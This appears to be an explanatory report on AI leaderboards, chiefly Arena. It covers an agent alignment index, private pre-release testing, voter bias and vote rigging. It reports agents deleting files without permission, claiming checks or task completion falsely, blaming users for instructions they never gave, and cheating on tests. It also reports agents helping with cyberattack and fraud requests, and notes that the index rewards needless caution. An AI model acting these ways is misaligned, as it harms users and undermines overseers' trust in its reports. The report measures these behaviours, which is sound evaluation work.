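- False attribution means ascribing something to the user that the evidence contradicts. An agent might, for instance, defend a change by citing an instruction that the user never gave.
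- Deceptive completion means claiming that a task is complete when it isn't.

The first edition covered 27 models and 90,000 sessions. Arena named GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 among the highest scorers and found that newer generations did better. Even the leading models made serious mistakes, such as deleting files without permission or claiming to have run checks they hadn't run. High scores here don't guarantee good behavior elsewhere. Grok 4.7 cheated in about half its runs in later tests by the security company Gray Swan.

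The definition of deceptive completion doesn't require an intention to deceive, so it also covers an agent that mistakenly reports that a broken program works. This makes the improvement across generations harder to interpret. A more capable model finishes more of its tasks and so has fewer chances to claim wrongly that it has finished, which means its score could rise without any change in its honesty.

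The index also rewards caution to some extent. An agent that stops early and asks about everything has little chance to exceed its permissions, so it would score well on unauthorized action even though it would be tiresome to work with. The index is therefore most useful when read alongside the main ranking.

The judging is harder to assess. One person spending five minutes on each of 90,000 sessions would need about four years of full-time work, so language models must do most of it. Their errors matter a lot when failures are rare. If an agent acts without permission in 1% of its sessions, and the judge catches every case but also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless sessions, the measured rate would be 2%, and half of the flagged sessions would be harmless. A second agent with a true rate of 0.5% would have a measured rate of 1.5%. The two agents would still be in the right order, but the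 second agent's measured rate would be only a quarter lower than the first's, although its true rate is half as high.

Even the order depends on the judge being equally strict with every model. Arena reported on 30 September that language models used as judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. Those judges were choosing between answers, and the bias may be weaker when the judge only has to decide whether a command failed. Deciding whether an agent exceeded its permissions takes more interpretation, so a judge might pass an action when the agent's reasoning resembles its own but flag the same action in another company's model. Using judges from several companies and checking a sample by hand would reduce the problem.

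Arena launched the index the same day it announced $200 million in new funding at a $3.1 billion valuation. Its customers may include companies it ranks, so outsiders have good reason to want the judging checked independently.

### Requests an agent should refuse

The Alignment Index covers agents that fail or overstep while doing ordinary work. On 3 December, Arena added a ranking of how agents respond to dangerous requests (凤凰网科技, 2026, *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉*). Arena took 735 requests for help with cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy from 180,000 real conversations. It gave each request five times to 15 open-weight models in an environment without internet access, and other models judged whether the agent had actually helped.

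The agents complied in about 15% of runs on average. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, complied least, at 3.6%, followed by Kimi K3.1 Pro at 8.4%. MiniMax's M3.1 Flash complied most, at 44.2%. It helped with 68.3% of the requests at least once in five attempts. If every request had the same 44.2% chance of success on each attempt, that figure would be about 95%, so the model must accept some kinds of request and refuse others fairly consistently.

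Agents that began by using a tool complied in 26.9% of runs, compared with only 2.1% for those that began with text. This doesn't prove that making an agent write first would make it safer, since an agent that is going to refuse will usually start by saying so. More worryingly, in 29.5% of cases the agent took some action before refusing.

Arena calls this ranking a preview. It involves no human user who might argue with a refusal, and it doesn't yet include closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini.

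## Private testing before release: Llama 4 and "The Leaderboard Illusion"

Before a company releases a model, it can enter several versions in Arena's battles under code names, compare their scores and release whichever it prefers. The other scores are never published. This practice became controversial in April 2025, when Meta advertised Llama 4 with the score of a version that the public could not download. Soon afterwards, researchers accused Arena of favoring a few large companies.

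### Llama 4 Maverick

Llama 4 Maverick is an open-weight model. In its launch text, which Willison reproduces, Meta praised Maverick's performance relative to its cost and said in the same sentence that "an experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on Arena. That score placed second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Readers could easily assume that the released model had earned it. Meta explained only in fine print that it had optimized the experimental version "for conversationality", as The Verge reported in an article excerpted by the AI Incident Database.

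Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. In them, the model's answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*. The downloadable version wrote more plainly and ranked 32nd when Arena tested it, below older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The differences between neighboring models were often tiny, so the 30-place gap in rank exaggerates the difference in quality.

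In a statement that Willison (2025) also reproduces, Arena complained that Meta's "interpretation of our policy did not match what we expect from model providers" and promised to tighten its rules. Meta spokesperson Ashley Gabriel replied that the company experiments "with all types of custom variants". In Meta's defense, Arena didn't specifically forbid customized versions, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes, and Meta had put "experimental" in the model's name.

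The votes were probably accurate. Visitors liked the experimental version, and more votes would have confirmed it. But Meta released a different model from the one they had rated, and an error margin can't show that.

### The study of Arena's data

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combined several sources covering about 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 developers, mostly from January 2024 to April 2025. Several of its authors work at Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena. They disclose this and explain that they began the work after one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in fewer battles than its closed competitors.

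Arena removes private battles from the data it releases, so the researchers collected 5,800 battles on the site between January and March 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had made them. They attributed 27 private versions to Meta, all shortly before the Llama 4 release, and 10 to Google. Meta had another 16 in Arena's image-understanding ranking. These counts are approximate because models sometimes name the wrong maker. The three months also happened to include a Meta launch, and another quarter might have put a different company at the top. *The Leaderboard Illusion* no longer names Meta in its abstract for the NeurIPS conference, which refers only to "one provider".

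The study's second complaint is that data from battles was shared unequally. Of that data, 61.4% went to closed models, including 20.4% to OpenAI and 19.2% to Google. The 83 open-weight models in the study shared 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models, whose makers release more than the weights, shared 8.9%. On its busiest day, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of all battles, while no model from the small company Reka exceeded 3.3% on any day.

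The more battles a company's models appear in, the more questions it collects from Arena's visitors. A developer that runs its model on its own servers sees every question the model receives. If another company hosts the model, the developer could request only a fifth of the data. Testing private versions also increases the total. Cohere collected 5.9% of prompts with one version in the battles and 19.4% with three. Old prompts are useful because some come up again, and 7.3% of those from December 2024 were repeated word for word in January.

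To see how much such data could help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model on the same number of examples but with different shares of Arena data. They tested each copy on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena's users, and had GPT-4o judge each copy's answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

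| Arena data in the training mix | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, while the exam score fell slightly. "The Leaderboard Illusion" concludes that training on Arena data makes a model do better on Arena but not in general.

That goes somewhat beyond the evidence. No people voted in this experiment, and a multiple-choice exam is a poor test of whether a chatbot answers everyday questions well. The Arena data may have taught the model to answer such questions better. The first 30% of Arena data also produced most of the gain, raising the win rate by the equivalent of about 154 points, while the next 40% added only 50. A company with millions of conversations from its own chatbot would probably gain much less than Cohere's small model did.

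"The Leaderboard Illusion" also reports that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles by spring 2025, although Arena listed only 47 as retired. This affected 80% of closed models, 88% of open-weight models and 89% of open-source models. The difference between these groups is modest, and the lack of notice seems the stronger complaint.

Retiring models can distort scores because the questions change over time. In a simulation with four invented models, the researchers switched from mostly one kind of task to mostly another halfway through. Retiring one model at the switch changed the final order of all four. The researchers chose extreme win rates, with one model beating another 90% of the time on the first task and 20% on the second. Real models' win rates rarely differ that much between tasks, so the distortion on Arena is probably much smaller.

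### How much luck comes from choosing the best

Private testing can raise a score even if none of the versions is better than the others. Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions and Arena measures each with a standard error of 5 points. Some will score too high by chance and some too low, and the company will naturally pick one that scored too high. The average excess of the winner is

$$\text{excess} = e_n \times \sigma$$

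where $\sigma$ is the standard error and $e_n$ is the average value of the highest of $n$ random draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten versions, $e_{10}$ is 1.54, so the winner's score is on average 7.7 points too high.

The last column below uses a standard error of 11 points, which is about what a model has after 1,000 votes.

| Equal versions tested | $e_n$ | Excess, standard error 5 | Excess, standard error 11 |
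|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 6 | 13 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 8 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 10 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 11 | 25 |

The number of votes per version matters more than the number of versions. Testing 50 versions instead of 10 increases the excess by less than half, while collecting 1,000 votes per version instead of about 5,000 more than doubles it.

Real versions differ in quality, and then part of the winner's advantage is real. If the versions' true scores have a standard deviation of $\tau$, the two parts are

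$$\text{luck} = e_n\frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}} \qquad \text{real gain} = e_n\frac{\tau^2}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}}$$

With ten versions, a standard error of 5 points and true differences of 10, the winner is on average about 14 points better than a typical version, and luck adds only 3 more points to its score. Luck therefore inflates the winner's score most when the versions are equally good.

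Much of the argument over the size of the effect comes from mixing these two parts. In a simulation, Singh and colleagues found a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 versions, although a summary box in the same paper gives about 100 points for 10. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the researchers chose the spread of scores arbitrarily. A gain of 50 points from 20 versions does imply a standard deviation of about 27 points, far more than chance alone would produce after a few thousand votes. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The formula for equal versions gives 14 if each version had 3,000 votes, so Arena's figure is reasonable.

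The researchers also tested this on Arena. They submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena answers that the error margins overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but the researchers object that a company can publish the lucky result and discard the other. Two different versions of a larger Aya model scored 1097 and 1059. This gap slightly exceeds its margin of about 34 points, so some of it probably reflected a real difference between the versions.

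### What this means for Gemini 4 Argon

Argon's standard error in week 42 was 4.6 points. If Google had picked it from ten equally good versions using those same votes, about 7 of its 1525 points would be luck. Its 18-point lead over Claude Opus 5.5 would shrink to 11, just inside the 12-point margin of error. Selection could therefore have turned a statistical tie into a measurable lead, but it could hardly have produced all 18 points, which would take more than 10,000 equally good versions.

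The votes cast after Argon's general release are better evidence, because Google had already chosen which version to release. Argon still leads by about 13 points, plus or minus 8, in those votes alone. It's impossible to tell from these votes whether Google chose a version that especially suits Arena's voters. If it did, customers at least got that version too, provided Google released the same model that Arena tested.

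Argon almost certainly went through anonymous battles before Google announced it, since Arena already had enough votes to list it that day. Claude Opus 5.5 could have collected its votes after its release, so its dates don't show whether it was tested beforehand. Outsiders don't know how many versions Google or Anthropic tried, because Arena reports private results only to the developer.

Luck in early votes would hardly affect the scores of the older models in the table. Even if Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had gained 11 points by luck in its first 3,000 votes, only 0.4 of a point would remain after 79,415 votes.

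### Arena's defense

The best argument for private testing is that developers need some way to choose which model to release. A company near the end of a project often has several candidates with different strengths, and thousands of blind votes are a sensible way to decide among them. Users then get a better model. LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model, and that the effect of luck on a model's score fades as new votes come in after release.

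Visitors also enjoy the previews. Latent Space's *[State of Evals] LMArena's $1.7B Vision*, the notes to an interview with Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, describes the appeal of secret code names and of voting on a model before anyone else can use it. Google's image model Nano Banana was on Arena under its code name before it became famous. A ban on private testing would end these previews for visitors, who vote for free.

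Arena also denies giving anyone special access. It says that any developer may submit as many private versions as capacity allows, and that large companies submit more because they build more. Arena says it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in the first months of 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. But Cohere's tests included versions submitted for the study itself, which weakens the comparison. Singh and colleagues count four of these in the text battles and say that Cohere had never tested privately before.

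The two sides also disagree about whether the practice was secret. LMArena points to a policy on unreleased models it published in March 2024. But in the same reply, it promised to revise the policy to "explicitly state" that every developer may test several versions. Evidently the old wording had not made this clear, so small laboratories may not have known they had the option. The researchers found no private models from academic laboratories.

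Arena disputed a claim that open models had only 8.8% of the data, putting their share at 40.9%. The figures differ mostly because the smaller one leaves out open-weight models such as Llama. Adding the two categories of open model in "The Leaderboard Illusion" gives 38.6%, close to Arena's figure. That is still less than a proportional share, since open models were about half of the total (124 of 243). The average closed model received roughly 1.7 times as much data as the average open one. Arena attributes this to showing the best models more often, because visitors prefer them, and says most of the best models were closed.

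Arena is more convincing on the size of the luck effect, but the researchers have a stronger case on disclosure, because readers can't correct for luck without knowing how many versions a company tried.

### The rules since April 2026

Arena's policy, updated on 30 April 2026, deals well with the Llama 4 problem. It requires a listed model to be the same one the public gets, so Meta's experimental Maverick would have qualified only if Meta had released it too.

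Enforcement is harder. Anyone can download an open-weight model and compare its answers with the published battles, but a closed model runs on its maker's servers, where the maker can change it without telling anybody. Arena doesn't explain in the policy how it would notice such a change.

Arena uses the preliminary label to address lucky scores. In 2025 it planned to apply the label only when a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, and to remove it after 2,000 fresh votes. The 2026 rule covers every model that went through anonymous testing, which is an improvement. But Arena now requires only "enough" fresh votes, so outsiders can't tell when the label should be removed.

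If Arena keeps the early votes, the part of the score due to luck also shrinks slowly. An excess of 11 points from 3,000 test votes would still be 6.6 points after 2,000 new votes, and would fall to 1 point only after 30,000. Arena could remove the excess at once by excluding all pre-release votes, though the model's error margin would then be wider for a few weeks.

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations, and Arena has fully adopted one of them:

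| Recommendation | Arena's policy of April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the scores of all private versions | No. The developer gets the results privately and may withdraw a version |
| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | No fixed limit, only the system's capacity |
| Retire closed and open models at equal rates | No such rule |
| Choose battles that reduce uncertainty the most | Partly. Usually equal chances, with more battles for new or leading models |
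| List every retired model | Yes, for models retired from battles |

Arena has done little to address the complaint about data. It guarantees only that 20% of battles will be between public models, so up to 80% can include an unreleased model. It also gives developers the conversations from their private tests to help them improve their models. The newer, undated version of Arena's policy keeps these terms.

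Limiting the number of private versions might not achieve much, since cutting it from 27 to 10 would lower the worst-case excess only from 22 points to 17 at 1,000 votes per version. It would help more if Arena published the number of private versions behind each new model. Readers could then estimate how much luck had raised the model's score, and companies would not have to reveal anything else about the versions they rejected.

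### How Arena earns its money

Voting on Arena and reading its rankings are free. Its income comes from AI Evaluations, a service launched in September 2025 that sells detailed analyses of model performance to AI laboratories and other businesses. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that annualized sales reached $30 million by December 2025 and $100 million by June 2026. Investors valued Arena at $600 million in May 2025, $1.7 billion in January 2026 and $3.1 billion in October 2026.

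The main customers are the companies at the top of the rankings. Zhang names OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, and counts more than 300 private tests by April 2025, before the paid service existed. According to the investment research firm Sacra, customers pay more as they order more tests, votes and prompts, and a few large customers probably provide much of the revenue.

This gives Arena two reasons to be lenient. A large laboratory that disliked a decision could stop ordering tests the next month, since it has no subscription. Arena may also lose sales if it restricts private testing, at least where companies pay for those tests. Neither is evidence that Arena has relaxed a rule for a customer, but it has declined to adopt rules on limits and disclosure, which its customers would probably dislike.

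Arena still presents itself as independent. When it announced its October funding, it argued that the world needs a neutral third party to check AI in real use, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). In the Latent Space interview, Angelopoulos compared the public ranking to a charity and said that no company can pay to get on or off it. Arena also speaks of "structural neutrality", a term that appears in TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks*.

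This argument has some merit. Arena's staff don't cast the votes, voters don't know which models wrote the answers they are reading, and the ranking code is public. Arena's customers also compete with each other, so favoring one would anger the rest, and a ranking known to be for sale would soon be worthless to all of them.

These safeguards work less well for decisions Arena makes before it publishes votes, such as how often a model appears, which votes to discard and when to retire a model. Outsiders can run Arena's code, but Zhang reports that Arena releases at most 20% of its preference data and keeps the rest for commercial use. The unreleased data includes the private battles, so outsiders can't check them.

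The week 42 table shows no obvious sign that paying Arena improves a laboratory's rank. OpenAI, one of the customers Zhang names, had no model in the overall top ten. This is weak evidence, though, because all the leading American laboratories in the top ten are customers, and rivalry among them would keep Arena from favoring any one of them. That rivalry would not protect a university or a small company from rules that suit all the large customers.

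## What voters reward, and how few votes can change a rank

Even if Arena treated every company alike, its rankings could be no better than its visitors' judgment. A vote records which of two answers a visitor preferred. That answer may be wrong, and both may be poor.

Visitors have become harder to please. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million blind votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all between models that had not changed. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. In the 14 pairs that met often in both 2023 and 2024, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. But in 2024, when most of the votes came in, the stronger model of each pair kept winning the same share of the votes that picked a winner. This is reassuring because Arena pools votes from many months.

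If Arena counts "both are bad" as a tie, pickier voters may still push scores closer together. A model that wins 60% of the decisive votes would lead by 59 points if 15.5% of all votes were "both are bad", and by 54 points if 23.3% were.

### Length, formatting and tone

Longer answers win more often. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking whose users also compare two answers from unnamed models. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than the other won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Users also liked rich formatting and answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suspects users took the wait as a sign of careful thought.

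These win rates could partly reflect better models writing longer answers. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the post that introduced style control, estimates the effect of length separately from model strength. The coefficient for length was 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. Multiplying by 400/ln 10 (about 174) converts these coefficients to rating points. If LMSYS scaled each feature to a standard deviation of 1, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than usual, relative to its competitor, would gain 43 points. That is more than twice Gemini 4 Argon's lead over Claude Opus 5.5 in week 42. The same advantage in lists would add only 5 points.

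The correction moved some well-known models a long way in 2024:

| Model | Original rank | Corrected for length | Corrected for formatting | Corrected for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Formatting alone seems to matter more here than its small coefficients suggest. Long answers tend to have more lists and headings, so when the fit leaves out length, the formatting coefficients include some of length's effect. The coefficient for lists rises from 0.031 to 0.111.

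*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) added emojis and tone to the correction. A language model sorted the answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but this figure doesn't account for which models wrote the answers or how long they were. In the fit, which accounts for both, every tone had less than a fifth of the influence of length, and emojis had almost none. Even so, the correction lowered Grok-3 and the experimental Llama 4 Maverick in the ranking and raised the plainer Claude 3.7.

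Cheerfulness is also different from flattery. A model can praise a terrible business plan in calm, neutral prose, and neither correction would remove any votes it wins that way. They also wouldn't remove votes won by a false answer that sounds confident.

LMSYS acknowledges that the correction can also penalize useful length, such as step-by-step reasoning. The surest way to isolate the effect of style would be to show voters the same answer with or without extra headings or padding, chosen at random. LMSYS said in 2024 that it wanted to run such trials.

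### When experts judge the same answers

In their 2024 paper *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues asked experts to judge battles between GPT-4 Turbo and two weaker models. *VisionArena* (2024) repeated the exercise for questions about images, and *Search Arena* (2025) for answers based on web searches. If experts and voters picked between two answers at random, they would agree half the time.

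| Study | Voters and experts agree | Experts agree with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Chiang and colleagues | 73–83% | 79–90% |
| *VisionArena*, without ties | 72% | 77% |
| *Search Arena*, without ties | 68% | not reported |

Voters therefore do somewhat worse than experts. If every battle has a better answer, and voters and experts each miss it independently at some rate, the figures for images imply that experts choose it 87% of the time and voters 80%. Such mistakes pull every result towards an even split. A model that gives the better answer in 60% of its battles would win only 56% of them, but the order of the models would stay the same.

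Errors that voters share are more harmful, because they can change the order. Surge AI, which runs its own evaluations, believes such errors dominate. It rechecked 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one battle, the winning answer included the claim that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which is 84% larger. In another, voters preferred an answer that put a line from *The Wizard of Oz* in the wrong scene.

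Surge has a commercial interest in this argument because, according to Sacra's *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model*, its public benchmarks help it sell research, data or evaluation services. In *VisionArena*, counting ties, voters and experts disagreed in 44% of battles, and the experts disagreed with one another in 41%. If Surge also counted ties, its 52% is worse than these rates, but by less than it first appears.

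The results may also differ because the judges were looking for different things. The experts in *VisionArena* chose the answer they preferred, so they may share the voters' taste for good presentation. Both of Surge's examples are about facts. Voters could agree quite well with experts about which answer is nicer and still miss many errors. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between voters and experts to voters' mistakes and overlooked factual errors.

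Surge is less convincing when it claims that voters spend two seconds on each answer and that Arena has no quality control. Arena does filter votes, and its data don't support Surge's view that emojis are an easy way to climb the rankings.

### Open-ended and expert questions

Many requests, such as one for a wedding toast, have no correct answer for an expert to check. The best toast is the one the person wants to give. *Search Arena* treats the preferred answer as the one that suits the user better, even if it isn't the correct one. Arena argues that good evaluations should reflect people's varied experience and "not just expert opinion". This argument is strong for the toast but weak for the cake pan, where the user presumably wanted a cake that fits.

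Harder questions also separate models more clearly. In November 2025, Arena introduced an expert ranking based on the 5.5% of prompts that require the most specific knowledge and reasoning. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compares Claude Opus 4.5 with Grok 4.1 in data from 1 December 2025. Grok was 5 points ahead on general prompts, but Claude was 105 points ahead on expert prompts, which corresponds to Claude winning 65% of battles between the two.

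The pair LMArena chose shows a larger effect than is typical, since Claude Opus 4.5 gained more from expert prompts than any of the other 138 models. Models that reason before answering gained a median of 15 points, while the others lost a median of 9. People who ask expert questions are probably better at judging the answers, though Arena selects the prompts and doesn't test the voters.

Scores in the expert ranking also take much longer to become precise. If 5.5% of Argon's votes were expert votes, it would have had about 270 of them in week 42 and a margin of roughly ±41 points.

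### How a few votes can decide a rank

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025), Huang, Shen and colleagues asked how many votes someone would have to delete to change first place. Trying every combination would take far too long, so they estimated each vote's effect on the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and refitted the scores. Deleting just two of 57,477 Arena votes swapped two versions of GPT-4 at the top. In both votes, one of these versions had lost to a model ranked below 40th. Such upsets have the most influence because they differ most from what the scores predict.

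The same test on other data gave these results:

| Data | Deletions that changed first place | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, text | 2 | 57,477 |
| Professional basketball games | 17 | 109,892 |
| Arena, images | 28 | 29,845 |
| Arena, web development | 18 | 10,501 |
| Arena, web search | 61 | 24,469 |
| MT-bench, human judges | 92 | 3,355 |

MT-bench uses 80 prepared questions and expert judges, which Huang and colleagues suggest may explain why it is more robust. It also had only six models, and the top two, GPT-4 and Claude v1, came from different companies. Two versions of GPT-4 would be harder to separate. The basketball result shows that a close race can depend on a few games even when nobody disputes who won them.

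Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi repeated the test on the same set of old text votes in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026), so their results don't directly test the 2026 rankings. They needed to delete five votes or reverse three. Both teams' methods find a set of votes that works but may not be the smallest, so the results of two deletions and five don't contradict each other.

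Their other results are more reassuring. Changing 30 votes at random hardly affected the ranking. Even reversing the 30 votes chosen to do the most damage changed the order of only about 15 of the 2,016 pairs of models. Moving one model past another by more than their error margins took, on average, about 13 times as many changes as swapping their places.

A similar estimate is possible for week 42. Near an even match, one point of score corresponds to 0.144 percentage points of win share, so closing a gap of $g$ points for a model with $n$ votes takes about

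$$\text{reversed votes} \approx 0.00144 \times g \times n$$

When the gap $g$ equals the rough margin of $680/\sqrt{n}$ points, closing it takes almost exactly $\sqrt{n}$ reversed votes, so a gap that takes fewer reversals is smaller than the model's own margin.

| Change in week 42 | Gap | Votes | Reversals needed | √votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 overtakes Argon overall | 18 | 4,892 (Argon) | 127 | 70 |
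| Opus 4.6 with reasoning overtakes Opus 5.5 overall | 3 | 6,272 (Opus 5.5) | 27 | 79 |
| Fable 5 overtakes Argon in coding | 11 | 1,233 (Argon) | 20 | 35 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro overtakes Kimi K3 Max in coding | 1 | 1,107 (MiMo) | 2 | 33 |

Kimi's tenth place in coding could therefore have gone to Xiaomi's MiMo if about two people had voted differently. Many more votes would have had to change for Argon to lose first place overall. The calculation ignores Arena's weighting of battles and assumes evenly matched opponents, so the true vote counts could differ somewhat.

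Removing a whole model can change the ranking more than removing a few votes. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed the most influential model, which appeared in 6.2% of the text votes, 28 of the other models changed rank, one by 10 places. Arena limits this risk by keeping retired models' battles in its calculation, even when it no longer lists those models.

### Deliberate manipulation

In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) ran a simulation based on 1.7 million past votes and found that a few hundred votes cast dishonestly to promote a model could improve its rank. About 27,000 such votes raised a small Microsoft model 15 places, while the same number of ordinary votes raised it one place.

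Estimates of how many votes a manipulator needs to raise a model's rank vary widely. Min and colleagues cite a parallel study, co-written by Arena's founders, which estimated that gaining a single place takes more than 10,000 votes near the bottom and more than 20,000 near the top. That study assumed that a manipulator would influence only battles involving the favored model, about 1% of the total. Min and colleagues included the other battles, which also affect the model's score because Arena fits all the scores together.

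Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, tested several kinds of manipulation on 100,000 public Arena votes. Each could raise some models by 15 to 20 places, and combining them raised one model by up to 45. Gaining two or three places took less than 2% of the votes. Models close to the top were harder to move, partly because they had already been in more battles.

All these studies used past votes, so they show what manipulation could do but not how much of it happens. They also assume that the manipulator can often tell which models wrote the answers. Arena tries to prevent this by dropping conversations about a model's identity.

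Careless votes can have a similar effect. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) found that Arena's filters were better suited to catching bots than to catching poor votes by real people. Huang and colleagues report that replacing 10% of the votes in that study with random choices moved two models by up to five places.

Arena's filter for abnormal voters addresses part of this problem. In January 2026 Arena began applying its filters more consistently, which barely changed the rankings. Limits on daily votes from one IP address make large campaigns harder. But an anomaly filter will catch random clicking more easily than votes designed to look normal. It is also much easier to change the rank of a new model with 1,000 votes than that of an old one with 80,000.

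### Votes from ordinary chats

In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into battles. It said that over the following month it would also add votes cast in such battles since March, so some models' vote counts could rise. The extra votes narrow the error margins and come from people in the middle of a real task.

But these voters have already read several answers, usually from a model they chose, and this may be why they favor models from the same company. They may like that company's style, or an answer may fit the conversation better when it resembles earlier ones.

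Arena's corrections for this bias and for the preference for the left-hand answer add two terms to the formula for style control:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(d+s+l+c)/400}}$$

Here $d$ is the difference in strength between the models, $s$ is the effect of style, and $l$ is the advantage of the left-hand answer if A is on the left. The term $c$ is positive if a model from A's company wrote the earlier answers, negative if one from B's did, and zero if neither or both did. Suppose two models are equally good, but the one from the same company as the earlier answers wins 53% of the battles. A $c$ of about 20 points can account for this in the fit and leave the models' scores equal.

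The preference for the left affects the ranking less than the company bias does. If every model appears on the left about half the time, the advantage largely cancels out even without a correction. The company bias remains because companies with many users in ordinary chats benefit from it more often.

Arena describes a single correction for company bias, which would work best if users were equally loyal to every company. Suppose the bias were 10 points stronger than average for Anthropic, and one in ten of a Claude model's battles followed an answer from another Claude model. The first model's score would then be about 1 point too high. In week 42, that was the gap between Claude Opus 4.6 in seventh place and Gemini 3.8 Flash in eighth.

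## How the same models do on other tests

In mid-October, Gemini 4 Argon and Meta's Muse Wonder ranked first and second in Arena's overall ranking, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was about 30th. Later that month, Astra ranked second, well ahead of Argon, on the Intelligence Index, an average of nine tests run by the company Artificial Analysis. Those tests mostly measure whether a model gave the right answer or finished a task, which Arena's voters often can't judge.

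### What the Intelligence Index contains

Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 of the Index on 27 October. Four subjects count for a quarter each:

| Subject | Tests and weights | Typical task |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% | write a report from a folder of company files |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 15%, Terminal-Bench 4.0 10% | change a real program so that its maintainer would accept the result |
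| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt v2 10% | carry out a research workflow, solve a physics problem |
| General | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% | answer a hard factual question or admit not knowing |

The Index is the weighted average

$$\text{Index} = \sum_i w_i s_i$$

where $s_i$ is the model's percentage on test $i$ and $w_i$ is the weight. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 46% on FrontierCode and about 60% on Terminal-Bench, so coding gave it 0.15 × 46 + 0.10 × 60 = 12.9 points out of a possible 25.

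AA-Briefcase produces a rating instead of a percentage, which Artificial Analysis converts to a share of the available points with the formula (rating − 500)/2000. Language models from three companies check each report against a list of requirements and compare reports in pairs for depth and presentation. Part of the Index therefore also measures preference, although language models do the judging.

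Scores from different versions of the Index can't be compared. Kimi K3 scored 57 in July, as Artificial Analysis reported, and 44 under version 4.3 in the autumn. The model was the same, but the tests had become harder. Raschka (2026), who adds Index scores to a gallery of model designs, therefore stores each version's scores separately.

### Five models side by side

The table shows the models' overall Arena ranks alongside their results on two versions of the Index and two tests of practical programming. The reasoning setting and date are in brackets where known.

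| Model | Arena overall | Index 4.3 | Index 5 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Android benchmark (11 Nov) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1st (high, 15 Oct) | 53 (high, 30 Sept) | 50 (high, 27 Oct) | 57% (high, 30 Sept) | 21.3% (high) |
| Muse Wonder | 2nd (15 Oct) | – | 44 (max, 9 Nov) | – | 13.3% (max) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3rd (high, 15 Oct) | 58 (max, 13 Oct) | 58 (max, 27 Oct) | 60% (max, 30 Sept) | 37.3% (max) |
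| Kimi K3 | 16th (max, about 11 Oct) | 44 (max, undated) | 32 at most | 13% (max, undated) | 12.0% (max) |
| GPT-6 Astra | about 30th (15 Oct) | 53 (max, 30 Sept) | 57 (max, 27 Oct) | 59% (30 Sept) | 28.0% (high) |

Kimi's figure for version 5 is an upper limit because Artificial Analysis gave 32 as the best score of any model with released weights, and Kimi K3's weights had been out since July. The Kimi scores for version 4.3 and Terminal-Bench come from Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max) vs. Kimi K2.5 (Reasoning)*.

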